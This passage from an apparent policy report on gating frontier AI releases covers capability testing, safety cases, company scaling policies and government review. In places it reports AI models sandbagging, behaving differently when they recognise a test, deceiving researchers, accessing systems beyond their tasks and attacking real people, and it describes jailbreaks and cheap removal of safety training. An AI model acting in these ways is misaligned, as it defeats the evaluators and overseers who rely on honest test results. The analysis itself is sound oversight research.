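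These forecasts concern public benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. For a gate, though, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size, and a rule that relied on the median independent forecast would usually have applied too late. The company leaders' forecasts were closer, but the rule would bind their companies, and they might forecast differently if a high forecast brought more regulation.

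A written forecast of a model's abilities can be useful even if it is wrong. A regulator could require a developer to make one before training, test intermediate versions of the model at fixed points, and stop if a version exceeds the forecast. To discourage developers from avoiding stops by forecasting every ability imaginable, the regulator would have to require the safeguards for each forecast ability from the start.

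### The evidence at a gate

Dangerous-capability tests are usually the first evidence when a developer wants to pass a gate after training. Testers give the model tasks from areas such as biology or hacking, often with safeguards off, and see how far it gets. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret. The task may have been beyond the model, the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Users may therefore later get more out of a model than its testers did.

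These tests can also be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The next question was whether the safeguards would hold. To answer it, companies need red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

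Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Red-teaming therefore measures how hard a safeguard is to break, and someone must still decide how hard it should be. Safeguards on open-weight models can be very cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A red-team result for the original model then reveals little about the altered copies.

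A safety case is a structured argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the argument for it, the supporting evidence, and rebuttals (reasons the argument might fail), each with an answer. For example, the developer of a flaw-finding agent might claim that it will not break into outside systems during internal use. The evidence might be that the agent never left a closed network in 300 attempts, and the argument that real use takes place on the same network. One rebuttal is that staff will later connect the agent to other systems. The developer could answer by requiring a new safety case before anyone does so. Without that answer, the claim should fail, however good the test results are.

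Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument that a model is safe: it cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could (control), or it is unlikely to try (alignment). As models become more capable, developers have to give up inability arguments one after another. The other two kinds depend on how the model behaves and how well people can watch it, both of which are harder to test than skill.

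Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long example of such an argument. Its part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Four others support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the models' actual training, and an assessment of their behaviour. A noticeably weaker fallback claim is that, if such misalignment does exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report also lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

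Rebuttals are worth more when they come from people the developer does not control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the argument can find gaps in its logic but not test results that the developer left out.

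### What a series of clean tests can prove

Even honest and complete results prove less than they seem to. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. The probability that every trial comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean series reasonably well, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

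Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series would have no failures.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular model gets far more uses than that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. Some failures are so rare that an ordinary test series would probably miss them. Anthropic, for example, found four cases of unauthorised access in its own evaluations, or roughly one in 35,000 transcripts. At that rate, a series of 300 tests would show no failures about 99 times in 100.

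The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and AI tests often break both assumptions. For example, 300 rewordings of one request may amount to only a few independent trials. Attackers search for the rare input that works and then repeat it, so the average failure rate hardly matters to them. Running more trials reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance but does not correct for a test that differs from actual use.

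One reason to combine tests with limits on what a failure can do is that a failure rate of up to 1% may be acceptable for an agent that can only draft reports, but intolerable for one that can change a power company's control system. A threshold such as "no failures in testing" is also incomplete until someone states how many trials are required, of what kind, and what failure rate they are meant to rule out.

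### Models that recognise a test

Testers face a further problem when a model treats a test differently from real use. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI ran alignment evaluations on it, which test whether a model behaves as intended when it has an opportunity not to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result.

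*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use when asked, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. However, every judge found text written by Claude models more like real use than text from other models, so a careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking. Questions that bring out the ability in one model can also fail with another.

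Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed awareness of a test, and in 39% of the others. The gap might arise because the more obvious hazards also look more like tests. In one episode, a model's reasoning considered whether it should refuse and concluded that the evaluators probably wanted it to carry on, which it then did.

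An experiment that changes only the model's belief about whether it is being tested is more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post, peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

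Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

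That disagreement makes a gate decision difficult, because both explanations predict the same clean result. Suppose a model completes 300 trials without a failure, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be under test. On the pessimistic reading, suspicion changes its behaviour, so only the other 12 trials give direct evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 22%. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the shortcut 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) If suspicion makes no difference, all 300 trials count and the bound stays at 1%. The true position depends on how strongly suspicion affects behaviour, which developers rarely publish. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43%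 of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how far or in which direction it changed the model's behaviour.

Evaluators can partly address this by making tests more realistic and by using a tool such as EvalDetectBench to find out which tests models recognise most easily. They can also run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluators measured. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in that situation deserves less weight.

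A more direct method is to alter the model's internal activity while it runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model, but an evaluator of a new model would not know this. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester has only if the developer grants it or publishes the weights.

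Sometimes evaluators give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results were unreliable. Whoever designs a gate has to decide in advance what happens in such cases. If a developer may proceed unless a test reveals a problem, it can proceed without the assessment. If it must first show that the model is safe enough, it has to wait until someone finds better evidence.

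## Company rules for refusing a release

When a test gives a bad or inconclusive result, the developer's own managers are usually the first to decide what to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published their own rules for that decision. The companies can change these rules, but parts of them apply to training and internal use, which government measures seldom reach.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

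Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July and sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research, which for now means research on AI itself.

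Anthropic has found automated research hard to define. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Yearly gains multiply, so if more computing and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

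Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop development or release. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For automated research, the industry list includes making a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry list unilaterally. Its own plan consists of security research, complete logs of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports.

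Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether planned development or release goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway. The policy gives them no veto in other cases, although a board can always overrule a chief executive under ordinary company law.

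Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every released model. They cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale research on its own meets this test. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that it has such a model in internal use, so the public may learn of the risk after staff have started using the model. The August Risk Report's contents list also includes a review before internal deployment.

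Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, but kept a duty to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

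Smaller revisions have both tightened and loosened the policy. In April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed the automated-research threshold, which no longer counts as crossed if AI tools make progress far faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stays flat or slows. Some changes followed lapses. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of updates that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but the change also shows how easily a company can adjust a rule it has just broken.

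In November 2026 Anthropic reached the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing to US securities regulators, in which the company bases this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Documentation dated 9 November had put the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

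On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He also disclosed a delay to training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Delaying training is much rarer than holding back a finished model. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, but outside the two situations above it does not require a pause or set conditions for ending one.

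### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model is rated High if it could widen existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. The development requirement is one of the few company rules that can apply before a model is finished, though OpenAI still needs a model to test.

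OpenAI's staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership may accept or reject. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking abilities at the Critical threshold in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. A Critical rating therefore requires OpenAI to add protection but does not forbid release, and OpenAI itself judges whether the protection is good enough.

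The April 2025 revision loosened the framework in some places and broadened it in others. It removed mass manipulation from the risks that can hold up a release, a change headlined in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The revision also extended the framework to cover misalignment during internal deployment. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this addition but objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

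Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law and depends on the compute thresholds in those laws. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so it can apply to a small model with a dangerous ability.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it tests for early signs that a model is approaching one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. It also added harmful manipulation to the company's list of risks, a few months after OpenAI had removed it from its own. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the choice of thresholds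 partly reflects judgement about which harms a release decision should cover.

It is less clear who may refuse a release at Google DeepMind than at the other two companies. Internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches a defined capability level. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, could not establish which internal bodies can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The institute recommends an executive-level risk officer and an independent audit.

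### How outsiders grade the rules

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, analyses them, treats them, and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

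Companies received some of their lowest marks on who can refuse a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

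These scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether it keeps the commitment or whether the commitment would work. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so Anthropic's top score is for the earlier version, which made a stronger promise to stop than the current one.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected public evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

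| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

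Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so small differences in the table mean little. Companies also score higher on one indicator if they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute promoted. The top of the ranking nevertheless agrees with that of Stelling and colleagues, who used a quite different method.

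The index's most important finding for a release gate is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

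### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company refusing its own release is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

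OpenAI cancelled a launch that was weeks away because of how the model behaved, even though the model was more capable than the one on sale. This is evidence that a company's own release rules can hold under commercial pressure. However, the pressure was lighter than it might have been. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, two cheaper models had followed it the week before, and a successor arrived about seven weeks after the cancellation. A company with nothing else to sell, or with a rival far ahead, would have found the decision harder.

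The decision also seems to have had little to do with the published thresholds. Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks, so managers probably applied their own alignment standard. Outsiders know that the model fell short of this standard, but they can't check what it was, how far short the model fell, or who could have released the model anyway. To judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard, they would need both models' results on the same tests and some assurance that the newer model had not simply become better at recognising the tests.

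Refusing to release a model does not determine how the company uses it internally. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its development to be safe within the company as well as for users, but the public cannot see whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, or for what.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. If companies seldom announce the models they hold back, outsiders cannot tell from the public record how often company rules block a release.

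### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. As part of this, Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI made a matching commitment that month. An evaluator with roughly an employee's access is meant to see how a company reaches a decision, not just the finished report that an ordinary reviewer sees.

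*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry.

A review published on 5 November illustrates what access to a company's internal information can achieve. The evaluation group METR used a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

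Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing that its research threshold had been met. The review may not have caused this, because an earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Still, METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic on a central point, based on evidence that no outsider could otherwise have seen. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the removals mattered to METR's findings.

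No evaluator can stop a release or a training run. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, but it does not have to wait for those comments before going ahead. Outside review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor that, unlike these evaluators, would have the power to order a halt.

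Giving evaluators permanent access makes it harder for a company to quietly break its own rules. An evaluator who sees the test results before a launch can object while managers can still change their minds. Whether that works depends on how freely and quickly evaluators may publish, and on who can end their access.

### The cost of stopping alone

The main objection to all these rules is that a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping the old promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this had not yet happened. Amodei adds a geopolitical argument in the November essay. He says that stopping AI development is neither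 feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a pause, but none offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such statement depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify.

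The argument is stronger against halting training than against refusing a release. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can keep competing because its researchers can still use the model, including to build the next one. This internal use makes the rule easier to follow, but it is also dangerous, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, so refusing a release may leave much of the risk in place.

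Recent events also weaken the claim that no company can risk acting first. OpenAI's refusal delayed it by about seven weeks. Anthropic announced its pause on releases without making it conditional on a rival pausing too, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. But the pause was only days old in early December, and a company that makes such a decision while in a strong position could reverse it if that position weakens.

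One reply to the objection is a shared standard for competitors. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Auditors or standards bodies could do this by agreement before any law requires it. The 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculate for a company copying its peers' best practices suggests that a shared standard is possible, since at least one competitor has already accepted each practice in writing. Agreements between rivals to slow down are harder, and a later section covers them.

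Published commitments are meant to work through reputation. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and claims that other companies soon become more interested in those practices. This is plausible for measures that are fairly easy to copy. But the index found that, with promises to pause, companies have copied one another in weakening them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, had already raised the concern that others would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse. It still favoured honesty about constraints over a promise the company would not keep.

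Law can bind companies that won't accept limits voluntarily, at least within its territory. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. That fine is tiny compared with the cost of frontier training, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law enforces whatever a company promises, it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Amodei now asks Congress for requirements that would not depend on such promises, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

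## Government review before release

Under California's SB 53, the state can hold a company to its published safety framework but cannot block a model's release. Other laws and bills go further, and the strictest make it illegal to release a model without the government's consent. They differ in what officials may refuse and in what happens if officials do nothing.

| Legal form | What officials can refuse | If officials do nothing | Example |
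|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Nothing. They can fine a developer that does not publish one or that breaks its own. | The developer may release. | California's SB 53 |
| Notifying an authority | Nothing at that point, though early notice helps them use any other powers they have. | The developer may release. | EU AI Act, for the largest models |
| Mandatory testing | Release of a model that has skipped the test, but not of one that did badly. | The developer waits, or releases once a deadline passes, depending on the law. | US Senate bill S. 2938 |
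| Approval | Release of any model they consider unsafe or cannot judge. | The developer may not release. | Medicines; public chatbots in China |

The US Congress has passed no such law for frontier models. The federal government has a voluntary process, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. That month, his administration also kept two companies' models from the public by other means.

### The executive order

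Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of hacking tests and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

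The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government could see a model some time before the public does. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. The access period is also tied to a planned release, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

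The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces that statement to a dispute over the draft. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry figures. The callers feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

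A developer has few rights in this process. Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asked, that officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and that the order gives nobody grounds to sue.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Ten days after the order, the administration restricted access to two models that had already been released. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. Amazon then told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department suspending access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own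 foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which governs what may leave the country or reach foreigners within it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and it has often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as the online forum Just Security explains. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited the department's power under the Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

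Lawyers disagreed about whether this was legally sound. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful. The rules apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person. The letter named the models themselves, but a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. The department's export bureau had said that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the decision had gone through no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

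With OpenAI, the administration used a request rather than a legal order. It asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. CNN's Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House wanted the model to go only to government-approved partners. OpenAI complained that this approach was not sustainable.

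Both episodes ended with the models' general release. The Commerce Department first let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to named organisations, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It later lifted the remaining restrictions. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that the administration never explained this decision or said what had made the models safe. Sexton also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, and asks whether Anthropic was being punished for its quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

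*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls the letter the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. That is a fair description of the letter's effect, though it came after release. Officials who wanted to stop a model could find a legal basis within days, but they had no rule for when to use it, and a company could not know in advance what would satisfy them. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's view that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process laid down in statute.

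### CAISI and the voluntary process since August

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal office, but it had little influence on these decisions. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but that its results apparently carried little weight compared with the views of people closer to the president.

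CAISI has about 30 staff and roughly $15 million for the year. According to Transformer, $10 million of that comes from Congress and the rest is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. By May 2026, CAISI and its predecessor had completed more than 40 assessments since 2024, or roughly two a month. Its agreements then covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the White House was pressing Meta to join, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

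The White House has also restricted CAISI. In April it removed the office's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May it had CAISI delete its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, though the testing continued.

The voluntary framework was ready by 3 August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official could not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. More than a month later the document was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the rules of the process secret is harder to defend than keeping the test questions secret, which stops developers from training models to pass them. Stan (2026),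 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read the framework were large, and that most open-source developers had not read it.

At the end of September, six companies signed a further agreement with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) calls it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

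A new Super Intelligence Force is to put the accord into practice. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reported its creation on 4 October under Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force has told laboratories to report incidents and has begun work with a 120-day clock, which would run out in early 2027.

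CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and is less independent than it was. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The move might end the isolation that made CAISI's findings easy to ignore in June, but it also brings the testers closer to people who would like a particular result.

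### Procurement as leverage

A voluntary process can become compulsory in practice if the government is an important customer. Tillipman, who writes on procurement law, explains that an agency can, without a new statute, make participation in the review a condition of bidding or give participants a better rating. The rating often takes effect first, because companies change their behaviour before a requirement is announced. The main contractor may then require its suppliers to participate too, so the requirement can reach a developer that never signed a federal contract.

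Earlier schemes developed this way. FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, then became something vendors needed in practice to sell to them, and was eventually written into law. An agency that cannot test a frontier model itself has good reason to rely on someone else's review, and officials do not want to be responsible for buying a model that causes a breach.

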